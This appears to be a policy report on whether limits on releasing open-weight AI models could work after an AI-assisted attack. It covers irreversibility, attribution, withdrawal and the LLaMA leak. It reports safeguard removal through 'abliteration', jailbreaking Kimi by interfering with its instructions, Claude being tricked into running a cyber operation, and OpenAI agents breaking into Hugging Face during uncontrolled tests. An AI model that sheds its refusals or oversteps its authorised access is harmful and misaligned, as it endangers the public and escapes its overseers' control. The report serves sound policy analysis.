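# Binding limits on the release of open-weight AI models after an AI-enabled attack: what is feasible

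## What open weights are and what forms a limit could take

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta, Google, OpenAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Moonshot have released models this way. A release limit is any binding rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on publishing weights. If attackers killed many people with help from an AI model, governments would come under pressure to adopt such a rule quickly, but many capable models are already public and cannot be recalled. Much of the practical argument therefore concerns a future-only limit, which would apply only to models published from a set date onward. Whether such a limit could work, and how much time it would gain, depends first on some technical facts about weights.

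### Weights, code and compute

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT turns text into a reply through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic, and a large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples to improve the replies. The trained weights contain nearly everything the model can do and are stored in a set of files, so anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model.

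Users of a closed model never get its files. They type into a web page or send requests from their own software, and the model runs on servers that the developer or a partner operates. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the New York University cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared a model to a helper that some companies let you take home and use as you want, while others control every interaction you have with it.

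"Open source" strictly refers to public source code, which is slightly different from open weights. A developer can publish a model's weights while keeping the training code and data secret. Policy writers have often used the term loosely. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) applied it to any model that a developer makes freely and publicly available, whatever the licence. The weights are what matter for a release limit, because someone who has only the training code must still pay to train a working model.

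Most of that cost goes to training compute, the total arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights in use at each step and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can calculate it in advance, but it measures the size of a training run and is only loosely related to how dangerous the resulting model is.

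Two cheaper techniques let people build on a finished model. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, which can add a language or a skill, or remove a habit. It takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training from scratch, and in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration expected the gap to widen. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Because it needs only those outputs, some of a closed model's ability can pass into an open-weight model without anyone publishing or stealing the closed model's weights, and a release limit alone does not prevent this.

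### Why a release cannot be undone

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control the model or see how it is used. NTIA pointed out that the developer cannot revoke access or moderate use, because people run the model on their own machines or on rented ones. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, can delete a listing, but anyone who has already downloaded the files can pass them on. Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent instead of a hosting site. BitTorrent is a file-sharing protocol in which users send pieces of a file to one another and no single party is in control.

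Fixing a released model is no easier than recalling it. Seger and colleagues observed that a developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a person exploiting the flaw has good reason to keep the old one. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described tracing or destroying every copy of a dangerous model as almost impossible.

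Releasing a model's weights is hardest to reverse when the model is small, because a small model can run on a home computer. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A government can serve legal orders on the owners of those data centres, so it keeps some control over who runs the largest models even after their weights are published.

Losing sight of how a model is used matters as much for an investigator as for the developer. Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, discovered that some users had worked with it in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, and CBS News credited the discovery partly to Anthropic's oversight of the system on which Claude runs. Such oversight is patchy. In June 2025, OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar over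 conversations about gun violence, but did not alert the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), the company found her second account only after she was identified as the shooter. OpenAI still had accounts to find, whereas a person who runs downloaded weights at home has none.

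Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training works by changing the weights, people who have the weights can undo it with further training. They can also remove the refusals without retraining, a practice known as "abliteration", and Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". In *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism reports testing 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts from real terrorist use cases. The models refused outright 57% of the time overall, but two abliterated open-weight models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

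In the same test, Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 were the safest models as released, while two Mistral models ranked near the bottom. The group concluded that whether a model was open or closed did not explain the differences in safety. Open and closed models do differ in what their developers can do after release. Users also jailbreak closed models, or talk them out of their refusals, but the developer of a closed model can notice, patch the weakness for everyone and close accounts.

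Many people want open weights because of the same properties that make a release irreversible. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests that had gone out of control. A closed model refused to help with the defence, and Hugging Face said it detected the intrusion only by turning to a Chinese open-weight model. A limit that prevented the release of similar models would harm defenders.

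### Five forms of limit

Legislators could write a limit in several ways, and the choice settles whom the law binds and what officials have to find out. A ban on release, a licence and a compulsory delay all act before publication. A ban on use and an order to withdraw act afterwards, and only they can touch models that are already public. (A ban on use is not strictly a release limit, since it leaves publication alone, but governments would reach for it in the same week.)

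A ban on release forbids publishing the weights of models in a defined class. It applies first to developers, but to have much effect it must also bind anyone else who might hold the files, such as an employee, a business customer with a private copy or a thief. Publication is easy to notice. It is harder for the authority to check whether a model falls inside the class, and whether an unfamiliar file found online is the banned model or a fine-tuned version of it.

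Under a licence, a developer may publish a model's weights only after an authority has approved the model. The authority needs access to the weights before release, staff who can test them and a standard for passing or failing. Seger and colleagues recommended that risk assessments consider how users might fine-tune or otherwise amend a model, which means testing the most dangerous version someone could make as well as the one the developer releases. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for government testing of every model above a certain level of capability before release, whether open or closed, but said he would not support a ban on open weights. His proposal would amount to a licence if a failed test blocked publication.

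A compulsory delay makes the developer wait for a fixed period, perhaps six months, after it finishes a model or first offers it through its own servers. The idea resembles staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step so that problems can surface before each expansion. NTIA cited an estimate that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. The authority has to check when the waiting period began and whether the model released is the same one that was held back. Because it doesn't have to judge how dangerous the model is, a delay is probably the simplest of the five limits to administer. According to Perrigo, people in the field widely estimate that capabilities appear in open-weight models three to six months after they appear in the best closed model. A delay helps only if it lengthens that lag, and a foreign developer not bound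 by the rule can cancel the benefit by publishing an equally capable model in the meantime.

A ban on using certain models applies to companies, public bodies, cloud providers and private users. Unlike the other limits, it can reach a foreign model whose developer ignores domestic law. In July 2026 Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on top Chinese models. To enforce such a ban, officials must know which models run on machines that other people own. They can get this information from cloud companies and government contractors, but they have no comparable way to get it from someone with a computer at home. A bank or a hospital would obey the ban, but it would do little to deter a person planning a mass killing, who has already accepted the risk of far heavier penalties.

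The last form is an order to withdraw, which requires the developer and the hosting sites to take down a published model. The authority can check the sites' listings, provided it can recognise renamed copies, but it cannot check hard drives. The order makes the model harder to find, which may stop a casual or incompetent user, but existing copies still work. Tech Against Terrorism, which does not ask for a ban on open models, wants intervention at the "distribution and evaluation layers". For a model already in circulation, that mostly means the sites that distribute it.

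### Where the proposals came from

The case for limits took roughly its present form in November 2023, when a large group led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The group accepted that open release had done more good than harm for most software and AI until then, and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. But they argued that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to release, "at least initially", and that governments should be ready to enforce restraint through licensing, liability and fines. Publishing ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, because many people look for bugs and fixes spread. The group expected the opposite for highly capable models, because attackers can strip out safeguards and add abilities, while fixes are slow to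 find and may never reach the copies in use. They thought a model might become safe to publish later, as society grew more resilient and safety methods improved.

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden asked for a report on models with widely available weights, and NTIA delivered it in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. NTIA considered whether to restrict weights, promote openness, or monitor the field while preparing to act, and it chose to monitor. It based this choice on marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights make possible beyond what closed models, the internet and other existing technologies already allow. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to track the lag between closed and open models and to retain the ability to restrict weights later.

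NTIA conceded that, under its plan, the evidence needed to justify a restriction might arrive only after developers had built or released the models in question. Because released weights cannot be recalled, a government that waits for proof, such as an attack, can protect itself against later models, but the model that supplied the proof will stay in circulation.

California came closer to a binding rule with Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and which would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) explains that the bill applied to models above certain levels of compute and placed a form of liability on developers, with the aim of preventing "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. Before they began training, developers would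 also have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to bill text quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. A company that can shut down its own servers still cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message, quoted in The Hill, he objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. The objection applies to any limit that covers only frontier models, those at or near the highest capability in the world at the time, and nobody has refuted it since. The argument resumed in Washington in July 2026, when more than 70 companies signed a letter against prohibiting open weights.

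### The assumed case

The event to plan for is an attack that kills many people and in which an AI model gave the attackers material help. Material help can sensibly be defined as help that made the attack possible, deadlier or much quicker to prepare, compared with what search engines, manuals and older software would have allowed. Using a chatbot is not enough by itself. There is no agreed number of deaths that counts as "many", and whether such an attack has already happened depends partly on the number chosen.

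Attackers who used AI have killed people. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 public cases in which AI gave operational help with terrorism, extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. One of the deadliest was the car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least a dozen people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the plotters' "in-house engineer" had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the chat history that Mother Jones reviewed contains repeated conversations about building and using firearms in the months before the shooting.

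Showing that the help was material is much harder. The Delhi engineer also had YouTube. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, said in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that AI might give an attacker more information faster but was unlikely to make the attack more "successful". Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, conceded to DW that a determined person will eventually find most information. He worries that AI is faster and, unlike a manual, can answer questions as a coach would. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, a May 2026 article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, mostly supports Dass's view and finds limited evidence that these tools significantly enhance what terrorists can do.

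The best evidence of sustained use comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who described using AI since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, work out new tactics and study failed attacks. These uses sound material by any definition, but Juelich judged in December, in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), that these cases had not reached the catastrophic, mass-casualty level that security officials and AI executives warn about.

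So the assumed case has probably not occurred, at least in its full form. People have died in attacks that AI helped to plan, in one instance a dozen or more, but no public account up to early December 2026 appears to establish that a model's help determined the scale of a massacre, or to trace a massacre to downloaded weights. The tool in both Delhi and Tumbler Ridge was ChatGPT, a closed model. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* lists popular consumer products for Boko Haram: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. These accounts may understate the use of open weights, because a company running a closed model has logs it can give to the police, whereas a model on an attacker's own laptop leaves only what the attacker failed to delete.

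## Finding out what part open weights played in the attack

In the weeks after an attack, a government would want to know whether an open-weight model had contributed to it. Investigators would need to find out which model the attackers used, whether they had downloaded its weights or reached it through a company's service, whether anyone had altered it, and whether the attack would have failed without it. They would have less evidence for each question than for the one before. The last question matters most, because the attack justifies a limit on open weights only if open weights made a difference to it.

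### Which model, and where it ran

A company that runs a closed model can store every request with an account name, a payment record and an internet address, and police can demand those records. When a model runs on the user's own machine, requests don't reach the developer, so the developer has no record of them. Investigators are left with what the attackers kept: the weight files, any conversations their software saved, scripts and notes. A hosting site may also have a record of the download, unless the attackers got the files from another person.

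Many people use open models without running them on their own computers, though. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) distinguishes between local machines, general cloud services and companies that specialise in hosting models. A specialised host knows which models its customers are running. Investigators who learn that the attackers used an open-weight model therefore still have to find out where it ran.

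The part open weights played in an attack can stay unclear even when investigators have transcripts of the operation, as a recent espionage case shows. On 29 October 2026 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked group, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group operated inside nine of them. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group relied mostly on DeepSeek, a Chinese model family with published weights, and on a second commercial model. CrowdStrike could not identify the second model, although it had recovered transcripts that included the operator's instructions in Chinese. It is also unclear from press accounts whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own hardware or used an online service.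 If it used DeepSeek's own service, a ban on publishing weights would not have cut off its access.

The group's attack software, ARTEX, has no model of its own. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that it can connect to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and many other providers, so finding ARTEX on a suspect's machine does not show which model it used. The FBI examined copies that attackers controlled and found Chinese models most often, mainly DeepSeek's Flash family. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* quotes the bureau as explaining that these models are capable and fairly cheap, and that they showed no observable guardrails when users framed a request as security testing.

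Even a provider's logs can point to the wrong person. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reported that Amazon found ARTEX users running models on stolen access keys. The provider's records would then lead investigators first to the victim of the theft.

Much of the evidence in these cases exists because attackers were careless. *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (Cyber Security News, 2026) describes a campaign in which researchers found the operators' logs in a directory left open to the internet. *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* (The Straits Times) reports that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from several Chinese state-affiliated groups, but said it could not always identify the model.

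Such gaps affect how to read the public record. According to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, most documented criminal use so far had involved closed models. Several prominent disclosures fit this pattern. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, recounts Anthropic's November 2025 announcement that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Claude, a closed model, into carrying out 80 to 90% of an operation against about 30 organisations. The misuse related to biological weapons that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 also involved Claude.

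Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion into its systems on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). No one had released those agents' weights. The case is evidence that a closed model can do serious damage and that its developer can trace the damage within days.

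RUSI's judgement probably understates open models' share of misuse, because misuse on private machines is rarely discovered, though no one knows by how much. The FBI's finding points the other way, but it covers only one tool, which is popular with Chinese-speaking hackers. Neither source measures all misuse or concerns mass killing.

### Whether anyone had altered it

If investigators recover the weight files, they can compare them with the published originals by computing a hash, a short code that changes when any number in the file changes. If the hashes match, the weights are original. The hashes can also differ without any tampering, because many home users run compressed copies with the numbers rounded to save memory. To tell compression from tampering, investigators would have to give the recovered copy and the original the same dangerous requests and compare the answers.

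Finding that an attacker used the original weights doesn't prove that the model's refusals were working, either. Mindgard, an AI security company, got Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to produce information on terrorism and biological weapons by interfering with its standing instructions, without changing the weights. CBS News reported that the work took a week. An attacker may not need to do even that much, because someone else has usually altered the model already. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, meaning one altered to remove its refusals.

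Investigators also need to know what the alteration changed. Removing refusals exposes abilities the model already had, while fine-tuning on specialist data can add abilities it lacked. If the abilities were added, much of the danger came from whoever supplied the data. The two cases call for different rules, because testers could find existing abilities fairly directly before release but would have to predict what fine-tuning might add.

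A model that answers every request may still be of little use to an attacker. According to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested 14 models on long tasks that imitate real crimes and found that they gave little practical help for fraud, although "uncensored" open-weight models posed more risk than closed models with guardrails. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* says that testers can observe how much a model helps only after its guardrails have failed. Investigators should therefore test the recovered copy of the model with its refusals disabled and measure how useful its answers are.

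### Whether the attack would have failed without it

Even if investigators know the model and have the full transcript, they still have to judge what the attackers would have managed with a search engine, an older model or a competent friend. In a case that Palo Alto Networks' research team published in July 2026, a hacker in China had connected a DeepSeek model to software that chose and attacked targets by itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* lists three attempts by the AI system, all of which failed. Only the attempts the hacker made by hand had any success. The researchers nevertheless credited AI with dramatically increasing the speed and scale of his campaigns.

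Vapor Panda used familiar techniques, and its main gain was also speed. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), a CrowdStrike executive said that hackers typing by hand issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In espionage, that speed lets one operator pursue many more victims, but it is less clear that getting advice faster makes a bombing deadlier.

Kapoor and colleagues offer the most careful method for this kind of judgement. Their marginal-risk test has six steps:

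1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The comparison in the fourth step can be with the internet, older software or closed models. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards fail too. They tried the test on two threats and got opposite results. Open models had made it much easier to produce fake sexual images of real people, and defences looked weak. They judged the added risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws.

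The test works poorly when evidence is thin. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. A minister who runs the test and gets no clear answer must still decide, and the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. Releases continue if officials must show added risk before restricting a model, and stop if developers must show that a model is safe. The test can't settle which rule to adopt, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it neither weighs the benefits of release nor covers risks that nobody has thought of.

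Its results also go out of date. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open models. By November 2026 the FBI was warning that ARTEX, running mostly on Chinese models, was particularly good at finding and exploiting neglected systems. Better data has been slow to arrive. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

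The baseline also shifts over time, because every released model becomes part of what "already exists" when the next one comes out. If five releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, no single release looks important, yet together they raise it by about 60%. After an attack, investigators should compare the model with what was available just before its release, to help judge whether that release was a mistake. They should also compare it with a world that had no open-weight models, to help judge whether open release as a practice contributed.

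The best experimental evidence here on whether AI makes the difference between success and failure comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous exchanges, were switched off. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance.

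With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but it may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The AI group also got further through the procedures on most measures. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

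These figures give a rough answer to the investigator's question. If AI help multiplies the chance of success by *R*, and never spoils an attempt that would have worked, the share of AI-assisted successes that needed the AI is 1 − 1/*R*. This share is about 30% at the trial's central estimate of 1.42, and about 62% at the top of the interval. On the central estimate, a novice who succeeded with AI help would probably have succeeded without it. If *R* were above 2, the novice would probably have failed without it.

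Applying the 30% to a real attack would be a mistake, because every model in the trial was closed, the participants were mostly undergraduates working alone, and the models date from mid-2025. According to the journalists Ding and Anderson, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November 2026 that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold where real harm was possible. A new trial comparing the model from the attack with older public models would be far more informative, but in Hong and colleagues' trial the participants' work alone took eight weeks.

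### What each finding would support

An investigation could end in one of five findings, and each favours a different response.

| Finding | What it supports | What it undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model | Monitoring and reporting duties for closed developers | Any release limit presented as the remedy for this attack |
| An old open model | An order to withdraw or a ban on use, both with limited reach | A future-only limit |
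| A recent open model | A licence or a compulsory delay, or a ban on releasing similar models | Monitoring without a binding rule |
| An altered open model | A licence that tests altered versions, and takedowns of altered copies | A licence that tests only the model as released |
| No decisive AI help | Ordinary counter-terrorism measures | All five forms of limit, so far as they rest on this attack |

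The first finding could still support a limit if the closed model was better than any open one at the time. Supporters could argue that open models would match it within months, and that the next attackers would have no provider watching them. That is a reasonable argument for a licence or a delay, but it depends on a forecast of how soon open models will catch up, and supporters should say so.

There is some reason to expect investigators to find that the attackers used an old open model, which would be the worst result for anyone who wants to regulate only the frontier. By August 2026, TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Moonshot's powerful Kimi K3 and believed that hackers found it too expensive to run. Hackers preferred DeepSeek, which was weaker but cheap and permissive. If terrorists choose the same way, a limit on the largest new models would cover models they can't yet afford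 but miss the ones they use. Running costs tend to fall, however, so terrorists may later be able to afford the larger models.

For a recent open model, the case for a limit depends on two checks. Investigators would have to give the attackers' requests to older public models, and if one did just as well, the finding belongs in the row above. They would also have to compare the model's release date with the date the attackers began using it. A six-month delay would have kept the weights from attackers who began using them in the fourth month after release, but not from those who began in the tenth.

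More than one finding can apply to the same attack. The operators whose logs were exposed on the internet had built both Claude Code, which relies on a closed model, and an open DeepSeek model into the same campaign. In such a case, investigators would have to work out which model did the part that the attackers could not do themselves. If Claude wrote the essential piece and DeepSeek did the routine work, the attack is weak evidence for limiting open weights, even though an open model was running throughout.

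## Withdrawing weights that are already public

If investigators traced an attack to a model that anyone could already download, the public would probably first demand that it be taken down. Officials who tried would face a very large number of copies and thousands of altered versions, and licences often permit both copying and alteration.

### What is in circulation

Chinese companies developed most of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4 family. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Kimi K3 as 22nd on Arena in the last week of November. Arena is a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Kimi K3 had 1,488 points, compared with 1,527 for the leader, Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon. Arena uses the Elo scale from chess, so that gap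 means voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. These votes reflect taste and are weak evidence of how useful a model would be in an attack.

GLM-5.3 worries security specialists more. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, dates the release to 4 September and shows about 410,000 downloads in less than a month. This count overstates the number of people who have the model, since automated systems download the same files repeatedly. But if only one download in a hundred left a lasting private copy, about 4,000 people or organisations would have one.

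Z.ai wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3, but many other developers use Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that gives users a permanent, irrevocable right to copy and modify the model. Artifacts Hub lists two recent examples, K2-Horizon with 375 billion weights and LLaDA2.2-mini with 16 billion. If each weight is compressed to half a byte, as is common, the larger model takes up about 190 GB and the smaller about 8 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

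American companies are releasing more open-weight models. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reported Amazon's first open-weight model in December.

Altered versions of the models are also public. In November 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer reported in its investigation *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could be used for cyber attacks* that there were more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed, based on a July count. The CBS News figure of more than 8,000 for the search term "abliterated" is later, but the two counts may rest on different methods, so the difference does not give a growth rate. Both probably overstate the number of distinct models, because one altered model often appears in several sizes and compressed forms. Neither count measures how many of the models are capable enough to matter.

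### How far the public models trail the closed ones

The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how powerful the already public models are. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

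*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the networks, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, though it trusts the network result less because it has few networks to test on.

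Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure using data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete.

| Source | Published | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
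| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure does not show that the lag has grown since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. Averages also hide large differences between skills. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had closed the gap and that trying to confine hacking ability to trusted users had become pointless. A month later, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's code and measured how far it got towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.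 The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. However, Kimi K3 did complete the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts.

Uren's claim looked more plausible by the autumn. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reported on 2 October that Anthropic had found Z.ai's new open model close to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's closed model from April. AISI had counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. It had declined to predict whether open models would match it, and one came close in about five months. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones, but its result is not far from Epoch AI's independent figure.

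A limit adopted in December 2026 that covered only future releases would therefore leave attackers with models about as good at hacking as the best closed models from the first half of that year. Only withdrawing weights that are already public could deprive attackers of those models.

### What a withdrawal order can and cannot reach

A government would first order the developer to delete the files and stop offering the model through its own service. A domestic company would comply, but Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are in China and might not. Even a willing developer has little power over existing copies if it released the model under Apache 2.0, because that license already gives everyone permission to keep and share them. Closing the developer's own service would still matter, since it is often the cheapest way to use a model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one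 long attempt at its simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with either Claude model. Users who lost the service would have to find another host or rent machines.

The second step is to have hosting sites remove their copies. Comparing hashes would catch only exact duplicates, so to cover compressed or fine-tuned versions the order must define how much change makes a new model. If a slight change is enough, people can alter the model a little and repost it under a new name. Requiring a larger change would force sites to delete harmless descendants too, such as a version fine-tuned for translation. Hugging Face could use a simple search to find and remove models openly labelled as abliterated (modified to stop refusing requests), though uploaders would soon stop using the label. Sites outside the country, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China, could keep their copies.

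Removing the weights from Hugging Face would still inconvenience many people. Popular programs for running models at home fetch weights from there by name, so a beginner who now types one command would have to find a trustworthy copy elsewhere and install it by hand. If officials announce the order before hosting sites remove the weights, people will know which model to download while it is still available.

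The next step is to send notices to mirrors, the other places that hold copies. Website owners can receive these notices, but a file on BitTorrent has no owner to notify. Authorities can press search engines and torrent indexes to drop the links, which makes the file harder to find. Notices to companies that rent out servers or sell access to hosted models would probably achieve more, because most people would need such a company to run K2-Horizon at a useful speed. At 190 GB, the model is far too big for an ordinary home graphics card.

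The last step is to make possession a crime. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 already makes it an offence to hold, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Legislators could create a similar offence for possessing the weights of named models. Police could then arrest a plotter for having the files, even if he had not yet bought any chemicals. But they would normally find the files only after seizing his computer for some other reason. The offence would also cover hospitals, universities and security companies that had downloaded the model lawfully, so they would need an exemption or time to delete it.

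Together these steps would mainly affect people who give up easily. Some attackers do seem to care about convenience. Boko Haram's members used popular consumer chatbots, and TeamT5 found Chinese hackers choosing cheap, permissive models over stronger ones. But withdrawing one model achieves little while people can easily download others of similar ability, so an effective order would have to cover all of them at once.

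### The LLaMA leak

Meta's experience in 2023 shows how little time there is to withdraw weights. On 24 February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole set, roughly 220 GB, on the message board 4chan.

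Meta was better placed than most governments would be, because it had written the licence, knew which files had leaked, and could file copyright complaints through the main American hosting sites' existing procedures. In March the code-sharing site GitHub took down a popular script for downloading the weights after one such complaint. But the torrent kept working, and a converted copy of the smallest model stayed on Hugging Face for months.

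By then LLaMA had become much easier to use. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that could run the smallest model on a MacBook by compressing its weights. Three days later, about ten days after the leak, a Stanford team announced Alpaca. The team had spent less than $600 to make the same model follow instructions like a commercial chatbot, by fine-tuning it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Stanford soon took its public demonstration offline, but it had already published the data and the training code, which other people used to make their own versions. In July Meta stopped trying to limit access to approved researchers and released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use.

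LLaMA was weak by present standards, so its leak is poor evidence of how much harm leaked weights can do. It also spread quickly partly because programmers were eager for the first good model they could run themselves, an advantage a new leak would not have. But programmers have since built the tools that LLaMA lacked, and a model released today can work with them almost at once.

### The Liberator gun files

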